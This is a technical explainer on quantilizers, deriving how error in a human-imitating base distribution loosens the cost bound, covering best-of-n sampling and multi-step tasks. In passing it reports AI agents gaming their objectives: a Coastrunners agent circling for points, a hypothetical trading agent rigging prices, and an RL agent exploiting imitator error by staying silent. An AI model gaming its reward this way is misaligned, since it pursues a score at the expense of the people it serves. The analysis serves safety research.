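# How an imitator's total-variation error loosens a quantilizer's cost bound, and how many demonstrations it takes to certify a quantile

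## Quantilizers, imitation and total variation distance

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to pick at random from the better actions available, instead of always taking the one it scores highest. Its designer supplies a trusted probability distribution over actions, a utility function that ranks those actions, and a fraction q. The agent draws an action from the top fraction q of the distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2015 and published a full paper on it in 2016. The reference page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build in practice.

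Quantilization addresses the problem that a utility function seldom covers everything its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 paper, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a real case in which a program learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost, and did not complete the race. An agent that searches every possible action for the highest score will tend to behave in ways like this.

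Taylor's guarantee limits the harm a quantilizer can do, but it applies only when the quantilizer uses the trusted distribution itself. That distribution usually describes what people would do. Nobody can write it down, so the agent has to sample from a model that imitates people. How much does the guarantee loosen when the model is slightly wrong, and how many human demonstrations would it take to show that the model is accurate enough?

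### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose there are k possible actions, and let γ(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action a. This γ is the base distribution. Rank the actions from highest utility to lowest and go down the list, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the threshold action. A q-quantilizer then takes action a with probability Q(a), where

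- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for every action above the threshold;
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains, for the threshold action;
- Q(a) = 0 for every action below it.

The middle rule is needed because the total usually overshoots q. Only part of the threshold action's probability then fits into the top fraction, and the agent uses only that part. Carey orders actions with equal utility arbitrarily, but splitting the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to γ would not change anything below. With q = 1, the agent behaves like the base. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches the best action that the base ever takes.

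For example, a trading agent might have four options each day, one of which is to rig the price by placing fake orders. Its utility function is profit, and γ describes what human traders do.

| Action | Profit | Human probability γ | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rig the price | $10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Large trade | $3,000 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Small trade | $1,000 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hold | $0 | 0.50 | 0 |

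Rigging takes up 0.01 of the top 0.1 of probability. Large trades have a probability of 0.19, but only the remaining 0.09 fits, so the quantilizer makes a large trade with probability 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. Average profit rises from $970 to $3,700 a day, and the chance of rigging the price rises from 1% to 10%, compared with 100% for a maximizer.

### The bound on cost

The argument depends on the inequality Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, which means that no action gets more than 1/q times its base probability. Above the threshold the two sides are equal, and below it Q(a) is zero. The threshold action and those ranked above it have a total base probability of at least q, so the part of q left for the threshold action is at most γ(a). Dividing by q gives the inequality.

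Now attach to each action a cost c(a) ≥ 0, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. The designer need not know what it is. Let h be the human cost, the expected cost of an action drawn from γ. Multiply the inequality by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = h/q.

So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, including one that an adversary picks after seeing the utility function.

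The trading agent meets the bound exactly. Suppose rigging the price has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. Then h = 0.01, the bound is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the agent rigs the price with probability 0.1. If q is lowered to 0.01, the agent rigs the price every day and the bound rises to 1. Since 1 is the highest possible cost, that bound gives no protection, so q has to stay well above h to be useful.

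The proof fails if costs can be negative, that is, if the base also brings benefits that the utility function misses. Carey derived a weaker bound for the case where no hidden benefit exceeds b. Adding b to every cost makes it non-negative, and applying the original bound and then subtracting b gives h/q + b(1/q − 1). For q = 0.1 the extra term is 9b. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base keeps any guarantee. That seems a serious restriction for an agent whose actions have large effects. From here on, we assume costs are non-negative.

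### Why no other policy does better under the same limit

Perhaps some cleverer policy respects the same limit on cost and earns more utility. Taylor proved that none does, and the argument is short.

Suppose the expected cost of a policy P is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a* and 0 to all others. Under this function, the expected cost of P is P(a*) and that of γ is γ(a*), so P(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so the bound on expected costs implies the bound on the probability ratio. The previous proof showed the converse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

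When each action's probability is capped at γ(a)/q, the q-quantilizer gets the highest expected utility. It gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other permitted policy could do better by moving some probability from a worse action to a better one that is still below its cap.

An action that the base never takes has a ceiling of zero. Carey applies this to agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to the demonstrations, which settle on one action. When actions form a continuum, any single action has base probability zero, so the agent's hidden loss could be arbitrarily large. A quantilizer avoids this because it keeps the spread of the base.

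The quantilizer's optimality depends heavily on requiring the cost bound to hold for every cost function. A designer who could rule out some cost functions could permit other policies, and might need to know less about the base distribution.

### Why people, and why a model of them

The bound h/q is small only if h is small. The usual proposal is to let γ be the distribution of human actions, because people avoid many harms that nobody has thought to write down. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A careless utility function might score that highly, but human researchers would hardly ever try it, so its probability under γ is tiny. The quantilizer's probability of choosing it is at most 1/q times as large, so it stays small however high the score.

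This is an assumption about the demonstrators. Carey states explicitly that the demonstrations must properly show any required behaviour the designer leaves out of the utility function. The assumption can fail. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If everyday acts carry large harms and equally large benefits, h is large even though people do no damage on balance, and selecting the top fraction may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

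The base distribution γ also needs some spread. If a person in a given situation nearly always takes the same action, a perfect model of that person will put nearly all its probability on that action, and a quantilizer with a moderate q will have little to choose from. γ is easier to think of as describing many competent people, or one person on many different days.

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to collect N proposals from the base and take the best. This obeys the same ceiling with q = 1/N, because an action a can be chosen only if it is among the N proposals, which has probability at most Nγ(a). With q = 0.01, people would have to supply a hundred proposals for every decision. A model that has learned from past demonstrations can produce that many easily. This model is called the imitator, and its distribution is γ̂.

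The two proofs above also hold with γ̂ in place of γ, but they then limit cost relative to the imitator rather than to the people who earned the trust. Carey, who trained quantilizers on recorded play of three simulated tasks, listed this mismatch among the errors that might undermine the theory, because quantilizers that have only samples to learn from "lack access to the base distribution itself". Another error was that the trained agent only approximated the distribution Q it was meant to follow.

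### Total variation distance

To say how wrong the imitator is, one needs a distance between γ̂ and γ. The total variation distance ε is a natural choice here because it translates directly into costs. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance between two product distributions*, set out three equivalent forms of it:

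- the largest gap |γ̂(S) − γ(S)| between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set S of actions;
- half the ℓ1 distance, ½ Σ |γ̂(a) − γ(a)|;
- the smallest possible chance that X and Y differ, where X is a draw from γ, Y is a draw from γ̂, and one may link the two draws in any way one likes. Such a link is a coupling.

Return to the trading agent and give it an imitator that is a little off.

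| Action | Human γ | Imitator γ̂ | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rig the price | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.01 |
| Large trade | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Small trade | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.08, and half of that is ε = 0.04.

The gap is largest for the set of actions to which the imitator gives too much probability. Here that set contains only rigging, with a surplus of 0.04. Adding any other action would shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. Both distributions sum to 1, so the surplus on these actions equals the shortfall on the rest. The ℓ1 distance adds the surplus and the shortfall together, so the formula halves it.

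Under any coupling of the two draws, the probability that both are action a is at most the smaller of γ(a) and γ̂(a). Those smaller values add up to 0.96, so the draws agree at most 96% of the time. A coupling can reach 96% by drawing one action from the overlap with probability 0.96 and using it for both. Otherwise, it draws the human's action X from those to which the imitator gives too little probability, and the imitator's action Y from those to which it gives too much. In the example, the human and imitator do the same thing on 96 days in 100. On the other four, the imitator rigs the price while the human holds or makes a large trade.

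Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1. The two draws cost the same when they agree, and their costs differ by at most 1 when they disagree, which happens with probability ε. A plain imitator's expected cost is therefore at most h + ε. The example again reaches this limit if rigging has a cost of 1, since 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.04. Taking the top fraction q can magnify the error to as much as ε/q.

Total variation distance doesn't depend on which actions the error falls on. If the imitator had put its extra 0.04 on small trades and left rigging at 0.01, ε would still be 0.04, but the error would do no harm. A bound in terms of ε has to assume that the error falls on harmful actions, because nobody knows in advance which actions those are.

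With four actions the sum takes a minute. Real actions, such as a page of text or an hour of trading, have many parts, and the number of possible actions k grows exponentially with the number of parts. Even when the parts are independent and both distributions are known, computing the distance exactly is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of counting problems thought to be intractable. Feng and colleagues give a fast approximation for this case, but their algorithm takes as input the probabilities of every part under both distributions. For human behaviour, we have only a record of what some people did.

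## Why an error of ε in the imitator adds ε/q to the cost bound

When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that quantilization depends strongly on how the designer specifies γ. If the specification is a trained imitator, we can use total variation distance to calculate how strongly. The arguments below are derived from the definitions already given and are not published theorems about quantilizers, though steps similar to several of them have been published.

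Everything here concerns a single decision, and costs lie between 0 and 1 unless a larger range is mentioned.

### The cost bound with an imitator

Let Q̂ be the quantilizer that samples from γ̂ instead of γ. The coupling argument put the imitator's own expected cost at no more than h + ε. The cap on a quantilizer's probabilities holds for any base, so Q̂(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

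Σ Q̂(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ̂(a)c(a) ≤ (h + ε)/q = h/q + ε/q.

Suppose people do something with cost 1 once in 100,000 decisions and otherwise do no harm, so that h = 10⁻⁵. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that samples from people's actions has an expected cost of at most 0.001. Suppose it samples instead from an imitator with ε = 10⁻³. Under the best coupling, the imitator does exactly what people do in 999 decisions out of 1,000, but the bound rises to (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³)/0.01 = 0.101, which is 101 times as high.

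The error ε has to be small relative to h. People cause harm once in 100,000 decisions, so an imitator that agrees with them 99.9% of the time, departing once in 1,000 decisions, could cause harm about a hundred times as often. For the bound to no more than double, ε must be at most 10⁻⁵.

The proof uses only the cap Q̂(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q. The bound therefore covers any agent that respects the cap, whatever its utility function.

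If the trained agent only approximates Q̂, the resulting error loosens the bound much less than an error in the imitator does. An agent whose behaviour is at distance η from Q̂ has expected cost at most (h + ε)/q + η, where η is not divided by q because this error enters after the selection. With q = 0.01, an error of 10⁻³ in the finished agent adds 0.001 to the bound, compared with 0.1 for the same error in the imitator.

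### Comparing two quantilizers that share a ranking

The bound (h + ε)/q limits harm, but Q̂ could be harmless and still much less useful than Q, the ideal quantilizer that samples from γ. A designer may therefore also want to know how much Q̂ differs from Q. If both rank actions by the same utility function, the total variation distance between them is at most ε/q.

This isn't obvious, because the two agents can have different thresholds. If the imitator gives the best actions too little probability, Q̂ has to go further down the list to collect a total probability of q, and it may reach actions that Q never takes.

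To handle this, let the selection weight w(a) be the share of action a's base probability that falls within the top fraction. The weight is 1 above the threshold, 0 below it, and somewhere from 0 to 1 at the threshold action. Then Q(a) = γ(a)w(a)/q. Defining ŵ(a) the same way for the imitator gives Q̂(a) = γ̂(a)ŵ(a)/q.

Both agents go down the same list from the top, and each stops when it has collected probability q. The agent that stops earlier therefore has a selection weight no larger than the other's at every action, so the weights are nested. This holds even with ties, as long as both agents break them by the same rule.

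Suppose Q̂ stops earlier, so that ŵ(a) ≤ w(a) everywhere. Then for every action

q(Q̂(a) − Q(a)) = γ̂(a)ŵ(a) − γ(a)w(a) ≤ γ̂(a)ŵ(a) − γ(a)ŵ(a) = ŵ(a)(γ̂(a) − γ(a)).

We sum this over the actions that Q̂ takes more often than Q. The left side is then q times the distance between the two agents. The right side is at most the total surplus probability that the imitator gives to the actions it overuses, which is ε. Dividing by q shows that the distance is at most ε/q. If Q stops earlier, the same argument works with the two agents' roles exchanged and the imitator's total shortfall, which is also ε, in place of its surplus.

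So the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as cost or suitably scaled utility, differs by at most ε/q between the two agents. The expected cost of Q̂ is therefore at most that of Q plus ε/q, and since Q's expected cost is at most h/q, the earlier bound follows. The new bound can be much lower. If the utility function ranks every harmful human action near the bottom, Q never takes one, and the new bound is just ε/q.

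The closest published results are about conditioning. When the top fraction consists of whole actions, a quantilizer is its base distribution conditioned on the action being in the top set. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) and *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game* (2020) both include a lemma about two distributions at distance ε that are conditioned on the same event E. After conditioning, their distance is at most 2ε/p(E), where p(E) is the probability of E under one of them. The factor of 2 comes from counting ε twice, once for the actions inside E and once for the change in the probability of E. A quantilizer adjusts its threshold so that the top fraction has probability exactly q under whichever base distribution it uses, so ε is counted only once.

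*Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) recommends conditioning on an event whose probability is large relative to the approximation error. For a quantilizer, this means q should be well above ε. At q = ε, the bound on the distance reaches 1, which any two distributions satisfy.

### The trading agent again

In the four-action example, people rig the price with probability 0.01, the imitator rigs it with probability 0.05, and ε = 0.04. The table compares the two quantilizers at several values of q.

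| q | Chance that Q rigs the price | Chance that Q̂ rigs the price | Distance between Q and Q̂ | ε/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |

If rigging has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the first three rows meet both bounds exactly. At q = 0.1, for example, (h + ε)/q = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. At q = 0.05 the threshold moves, and Q's top fraction is mostly large trades, whereas Q̂'s consists entirely of rigging. At q = 0.01 even the ideal quantilizer rigs the price every day, so the imitator's error cannot add any harm.

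With q = 0.1, average daily profit rises from $3,700 for Q to $6,500 for Q̂. Anyone who judged the agents by profit would conclude that the imitator had improved on the people.

### An imitator that reaches the bound

The trading example reflects a general pattern. Suppose people never take some action a*, which has cost 1 and which the utility function ranks first. The imitator copies people perfectly, except that it moves probability ε from a harmless, low-ranked action to a*, so its total-variation distance from people is ε. The quantilizer fills its top fraction q from a* first, so it takes a* with probability min(1, ε/q). With ε = 10⁻³ and q = 0.01, it takes a* in one decision out of ten, even though people never do.

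The expected cost can reach the full bound of (h + ε)/q if there is a second action b that also has cost 1, that people take with probability h, and that ranks just behind a*. Every other action has cost 0. If h + ε ≤ q, the quantilizer takes a* or b with probability exactly (h + ε)/q, so no better bound is possible from h, ε and q alone.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to think a real imitator might make its mistakes in such an unfortunate place. The agents in the paper maximize a reward while staying close to an imitator, which is how companies usually fine-tune language models. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out every action that people would never take, so it gives some of those actions a little probability. The agent then seeks out the ones that score well.

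They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for the action divided by the imitator's. An agent can be close to the imitator in this sense without being close to the people being imitated. In their simplest example, a person never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

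Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an openly available language model, served as the imitator and the agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The agent received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. When the total divergence allowed was 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. At 10 nats it did this only part of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged pairs of transcripts and preferred the plain imitator to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

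The 10-nat limit corresponds to selecting about one outcome in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues judged it implausible, without a count of the training data, that even one in 22,000 human conversations would feature a teacher who kept silent in this way. If they're right, the imitator gave silence more probability than people do, and the agent found the excess. The agents were also under much more optimization pressure than a typical quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because no probability ratio exceeds 1/q. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect would be at q = 0.01.

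Suppose an agent maximizes utility subject only to a limit on its total variation distance from a base. In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximize utility, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted person. The worst-case imitator above does just this when it moves its whole error onto a*. Total variation would therefore be a poor constraint on the agent. This warning is easy to misapply to a quantilizer, where total variation only describes the imitator's error and the cap γ̂(a)/q restrains the agent.

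### Taking the best of n samples

If the agent instead takes the best of n samples, n replaces 1/q, and a coupling argument directly bounds how much the imitator's error can change the output.

Draw one action from people and one from the imitator, linked by the best coupling so that they agree with probability 1 − ε. Do this n times independently. All n pairs agree with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case the two lists of candidates are identical and so are the winners. The outputs therefore differ in total variation by at most

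1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses the same construction for a list of yes/no variables. The step from the list to the winner is an instance of the data processing inequality, by which no procedure, random or not, can increase the total variation distance between its inputs. *Algorithmic Decorrelation and Planted Clique in Dependent Random Graphs* (2023) states this inequality as a lemma.

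The cost bound also carries over. Best-of-n selects each action with at most n times its base probability, so the expected cost is at most n(h + ε). In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given action when no two actions have the same utility. It is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the base probability of drawing an action that ranks no higher than the given one, and F⁻ is the base probability of drawing one that ranks lower. For the top-ranked action, F = 1, so if its base probability is p, the formula gives 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

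The bound on the outputs holds with equality for the worst-case imitator. This imitator gives a* probability ε, so best-of-n picks a* with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, whereas it never picks a* from human candidates. For ε = 10⁻³ and n = 100, the probability is 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 for an exact 0.01-quantilizer.

With ten samples in the trading example, the chance of rigging is 0.096 when the candidates come from people and 0.401 when they come from the imitator. The two agents differ by 0.306, which is within the bound of 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.335.

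Beirami and colleagues concluded that n below 1,000 is enough for a very good tradeoff between winning comparisons against the base model and drifting away from it. That recommendation doesn't account for errors in the base model itself. At n = 1,000 and with an imitation error of 10⁻³, in 63% of its decisions the agent could take an action that people never take.

The approximation nε is sometimes far too high. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that the total-variation distance between two lists of independent draws is at least a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared single-draw distances. If all n draws have the same error ε, this lower limit is of order √n·ε, while the upper limit is nε. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives the same two limits and notes that the single-draw distances alone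 don't determine where the true value lies between them.

Which end applies depends on how common the affected actions are. Suppose people choose between two actions with equal probability and the imitator chooses one of them with probability 0.501. A hundred draws from each then differ by about 0.008 in total variation, not 0.1, because the expected count of that action rises by only a tenth, while its standard deviation is about 5. If people never take the action, as in the worst case for safety, a single occurrence is enough to identify the imitator, and the distance grows almost in proportion to n.

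A large n is risky even when the base is exactly right, because the utility function has errors too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that with an imperfect reward model, performance degrades once n passes a critical value. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, even though the modelled reward of the selected answers stayed high. They devised a sampling method that stops increasing the modelled reward past a certain point. They measure the reward model's errors on answers from the base model, so their guarantees do not cover the additional error from a base that itself differs from people.

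### Larger costs

If costs run from 0 to C instead of 0 to 1, we can divide every cost by C, apply the bound, and multiply back by C. The human term is still h/q, with h now in the new units, and the imitation term becomes εC/q.

Suppose the trading agent's worst possible action loses $50 million, and people take it once in 100,000 decisions. Then h = $500, and a 0.01-quantilizer that samples from people has an expected cost of at most $50,000 per decision. Sampling from an imitator with ε = 10⁻³ instead raises that bound by $5 million. The increase is so large because the imitation term scales with the worst possible loss, however rarely people cause it, while h stays low because they rarely do.

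If costs have no upper limit, a small ε/q does not limit the quantilizer's expected cost. In the worst-case example, let a* cost M. People never take a*, so it adds nothing to h, but the quantilizer's expected cost is Mε/q, which grows without limit as M grows. Carey found this unlimited hidden loss in agents that mix imitating with maximizing, and an imitator with even a tiny ε can bring it back in a quantilizer.

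Taylor's original bound needs no upper limit on costs, because h already includes any catastrophe that people sometimes risk. A designer who replaces γ with γ̂ and knows only ε loses this advantage, and would need some limit on the probability the imitator gives each action to regain it.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

Many imitation errors add much less than ε/q to the cost. In the proof for two quantilizers, the sum on the right multiplies each error by the selection weight of whichever agent stops earlier, so errors entirely below that agent's threshold add nothing to the sum.

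For example, if the trading imitator moves 0.04 of probability from holding to small trades, rather than to rigging, the bound on the distance between Q̂ and Q at q = 0.1 is still 0.4. But neither holding nor small trades are near the top tenth, so Q̂ behaves exactly like Q.

Errors on high-ranked actions can be harmless too. An imitator that gives too much probability to a profitable, honest trade may change the agent's behaviour by the full ε/q without adding any cost. The danger is extra probability on actions that are both harmful and highly ranked.

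Giving some actions too little probability can also change what the agent does. Suppose the imitator gives large trades a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.19 and gives the difference to small trades, so ε = 0.04. At q = 0.2, Q never makes a small trade, but Q̂ makes one with probability 0.2 because better actions no longer fill the top 0.2 of the imitator's distribution. If small trades had a hidden cost, Q̂ would incur it and Q would not. The imitator also overstates the probability of small trades, but at q = 0.2 the change in behavior comes entirely from the probability missing from large trades.

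A more extreme case appears in *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post about agents that interpolate between imitating and maximizing. It considers an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human does. When trained to fill in puzzles as a human would, the AI usually fails to solve them. If the human usually succeeds, ε is close to 1 and the cost bound is too loose to be informative, even though a wrongly completed puzzle hurts nobody. The error does make the quantilizer less useful, because with this imitator as its base it is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless q is extremely small.

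Published guarantees for related methods also weaken as q shrinks. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses agents that imitate only the actions with the highest estimated value in a set of recorded behaviour. Its bound contains an error term that grows roughly as 1/q^1.5, faster than 1/q, as the selected fraction q shrinks. The two rates are not directly comparable, because that term also covers errors in the estimated values and the effects of unfamiliar situations. The paper describes the bound as probably much too pessimistic.

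A designer still can't assume a smaller error, because the harmful actions are unknown. The designer knows the utility ranking and could look for errors in its top fraction q, but few human demonstrations fall there. With q = 0.01, only about one in a hundred does.

### How much error a cost budget allows

Suppose the designer will accept an expected cost of at most B per decision. The bound guarantees this if (h + ε)/q ≤ B, which rearranges to

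ε ≤ s, where s = qB − h.

The error allowance is s = qB − h. The worst-case example shows that this is the loosest possible limit on ε without further information. If ε exceeds s and B is below 1, some imitator at distance ε and some cost function with human cost h will exceed the budget. For best-of-n, replace q with 1/n, so the allowance is B/n − h. If costs run up to C instead of 1, the allowance shrinks to (qB − h)/C.

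With h = 10⁻⁵ and a budget of B = 0.01, the allowance falls quickly as the quantilizer becomes more selective.

| q | Error allowance s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00099 |
| 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0 |

The imitator's error of ε = 10⁻³ is slightly above the allowance at q = 0.1 and 11 times the allowance at q = 0.01. Solving the rule for q gives q ≥ (h + ε)/B, which is 0.101 for this imitator. The designer can therefore safely select from about the top tenth of the imitator's actions, whereas a perfect imitator would have allowed selection from the top thousandth.

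The designer also has to estimate h. An overestimate is safe because it only makes s smaller, but an underestimate permits more imitation error than the budget allows.

The allowance is zero at q = h/B and negative below that, so even with a perfect imitator, the designer cannot lower q below h/B and keep the guarantee. To select more strictly, the designer would need demonstrators who do less harm, or a larger budget.

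## Many situations and many steps

The bound so far covers one decision in one situation. A working agent faces a different situation almost every time and often has to act many times before anyone can judge the result.

### An error averaged over situations

Let x be a situation, meaning everything the agent can see before it acts, such as an email thread or the day's prices. A demonstration normally records one situation and the one thing somebody did in it. Nobody collects a hundred human replies to the same email thread, so the records say little about how accurate the imitator is on any particular thread. They can support an estimate only of the distance between two distributions over pairs of situation and action. If people and the imitator face the same mix of situations, that distance is an average:

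ε = Σ p(x)ε(x),

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs and ε(x) is the imitator's error in it.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q in every situation has an expected cost of at most (h(x) + ε(x))/q in situation x, where h(x) is the human cost and ε(x) is the imitator's total-variation error in that situation. Averaging over situations gives the earlier bound, (h + ε)/q.

The bound is much weaker for a single situation. An average error of ε implies only that ε(x) ≤ ε/p(x), so the imitation term in situation x can be as large as ε/(p(x)q). Suppose a trading agent faces a market crash on one day in 1,000, and its imitator has an average error of 10⁻⁵. If all the error fell on crash days, the error on those days would be 10⁻². With q = 0.1, imitation error could then add as much as 0.1 to the expected cost on a crash day, but at most 10⁻⁴ to the average over all days.

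The imitator's errors are probably concentrated in rare situations. It has seen the fewest examples of these, so the uncertainty that Cohen and colleagues described is likely to be greatest there.

Carey made a related point about language models such as GPT-3 in a short forum post. Because these models generate human-like text, one can think of them as quantilizers that sample from a very small fraction of all human text, equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. With all human text as the base distribution, fixing a prompt of probability p discards every text that begins differently and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/p, the same cap that a p-quantilizer obeys. If the agent then picks from the best fraction q of the replies, the combined cap is 1/(pq). For a prompt that people write once in a million documents and q = 0.01, the cap is 100 million.

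The human cost can grow by the same factor, since in general we know only that h(x) ≤ h/p(x). A designer may have good reason to think that people behave well in some rare situation, and can then use a smaller h(x). It is harder to argue that the imitator is accurate there, because few demonstrations are available to check it.

The mix of situations can also change after deployment. If the agent meets some situations up to r times as often as the demonstrators did, the average bound rises to at most r(h + ε)/q. There is no bound for situations the demonstrators never met. Users who write their own prompts can make r very large.

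### From one step to a whole trajectory

Suppose the agent acts H times. After each action the environment moves to a new state, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The full record of states and actions is a trajectory. If the imitator's error at each step is at most ε₁, averaged over the states that people reach at that step, then the total variation distance between the imitator's trajectories and people's is at most Hε₁.

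The proof replaces the imitator with people one step at a time. Let Pⱼ be the distribution of trajectories when people take the first j steps and the imitator takes the rest, so that P₀ is the imitator alone and P_H is people alone. In both Pⱼ₋₁ and Pⱼ, people take every step before step j, so the states at step j have the same distribution as when people act throughout. The two differ only in who acts at step j, which creates a distance of at most ε₁. The imitator takes all later steps in both, and by the data processing inequality these shared steps cannot increase the distance. By the triangle inequality, the distance between P₀ and P_H is then at most Hε₁.

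*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same argument to compare two models of an environment. Applying a lemma from *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) once per step also gives the result. The lemma bounds the distance between two joint distributions by the distance between their first parts plus the average distance between their second parts given the first.

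In the proof, it matters that people take the early steps. If the imitator acted first, its errors would have to be measured in the states it reaches, where there may be no demonstrations.

If the cost of a whole trajectory lies between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected cost is at most h + Hε₁, where h is now the human cost per trajectory. Papers on imitation learning often give a factor of H² instead, because they let every step cost up to 1. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in the worst case, an agent that makes a mistake never recovers. The chance that it has made one by step t is about tε₁, and summing over all H steps gives about H²ε₁/2. The paper compares this to a car that leaves the road and can't get back unless the driver knows how the car responds. When the learner knows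 how the environment responds, the best achievable rate improves from H² to H^1.5.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state the standard bound in a form that covers both conventions. The loss is at most of order RH times the average error per step, where R is the largest possible total reward. With R = 1 this matches Hε₁, and the bound is tight even in some environments with only three states. Some training methods avoid the growth with H when the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, but a bound on ε₁ alone does not guarantee this.

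The error per step has to be a total variation distance. If a robot's motor commands always differ slightly from those of a deterministic demonstrator, its squared error is tiny but its total variation distance is 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this kind of control problem, where the error over a trajectory can be exponentially larger than the squared error on the demonstrator's own states. A low training loss in such a task therefore gives no bound on ε₁.

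### Quantilizing whole trajectories

The safer way to quantilize a task with many steps is to treat the whole trajectory as one action. For example, a writing agent could draft ten complete letters and send the best, instead of choosing each word from the best tenth of words. The one-decision bound then applies with Hε₁ in place of ε, so the expected cost is at most (h + Hε₁)/q and the imitation error adds at most Hε₁/q.

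When the environment responds to the agent, the agent can't choose a trajectory directly. In the experiments described earlier, Carey treated whole policies as the actions, where a policy gives an action for every state. The cost bound still holds. If no policy gets more than 1/q times its base probability, neither does any trajectory, because the environment responds to a given policy in the same way whoever selected it.

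A longer task allows less error at each step. The designer needs Hε₁ ≤ s, so ε₁ can be at most (qB − h)/H. With the earlier figures of h = 10⁻⁵, B = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the allowance of 0.00099 becomes about 10⁻⁴ per step for a ten-step task and about 10⁻⁶ per step for a thousand-step task.

### Quantilizing each step

Quantilizing each step separately is more convenient, since the agent never has to generate complete trajectories and throw most of them away. But the guarantee is far weaker, because each step can make a state up to 1/q times more likely than it is for people, and these factors multiply.

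To bound the cost, split the probability the agent gives each action into the part that fits under the human cap γ(a|s)/q and the excess above it. In state s the excess totals at most ε(s)/q. While the agent's choices fit under the human cap, it reaches any state at step t at most q^−(t−1) times as often as people do. The chance that its first excess choice comes at step t is therefore at most

q^−(t−1) · ε₁/q = ε₁q⁻ᵗ.

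Trajectories with no excess choice contribute at most h/qᴴ to the expected cost, and any other trajectory costs at most 1. The total is at most

h/qᴴ + ε₁(q⁻¹ + q⁻² + … + q⁻ᴴ).

The table gives the part that comes from imitation error, for ε₁ = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1.

| Steps H | Whole trajectories, Hε₁/q | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.00111 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.111 |
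| 6 | 0.00006 | 1.11 |
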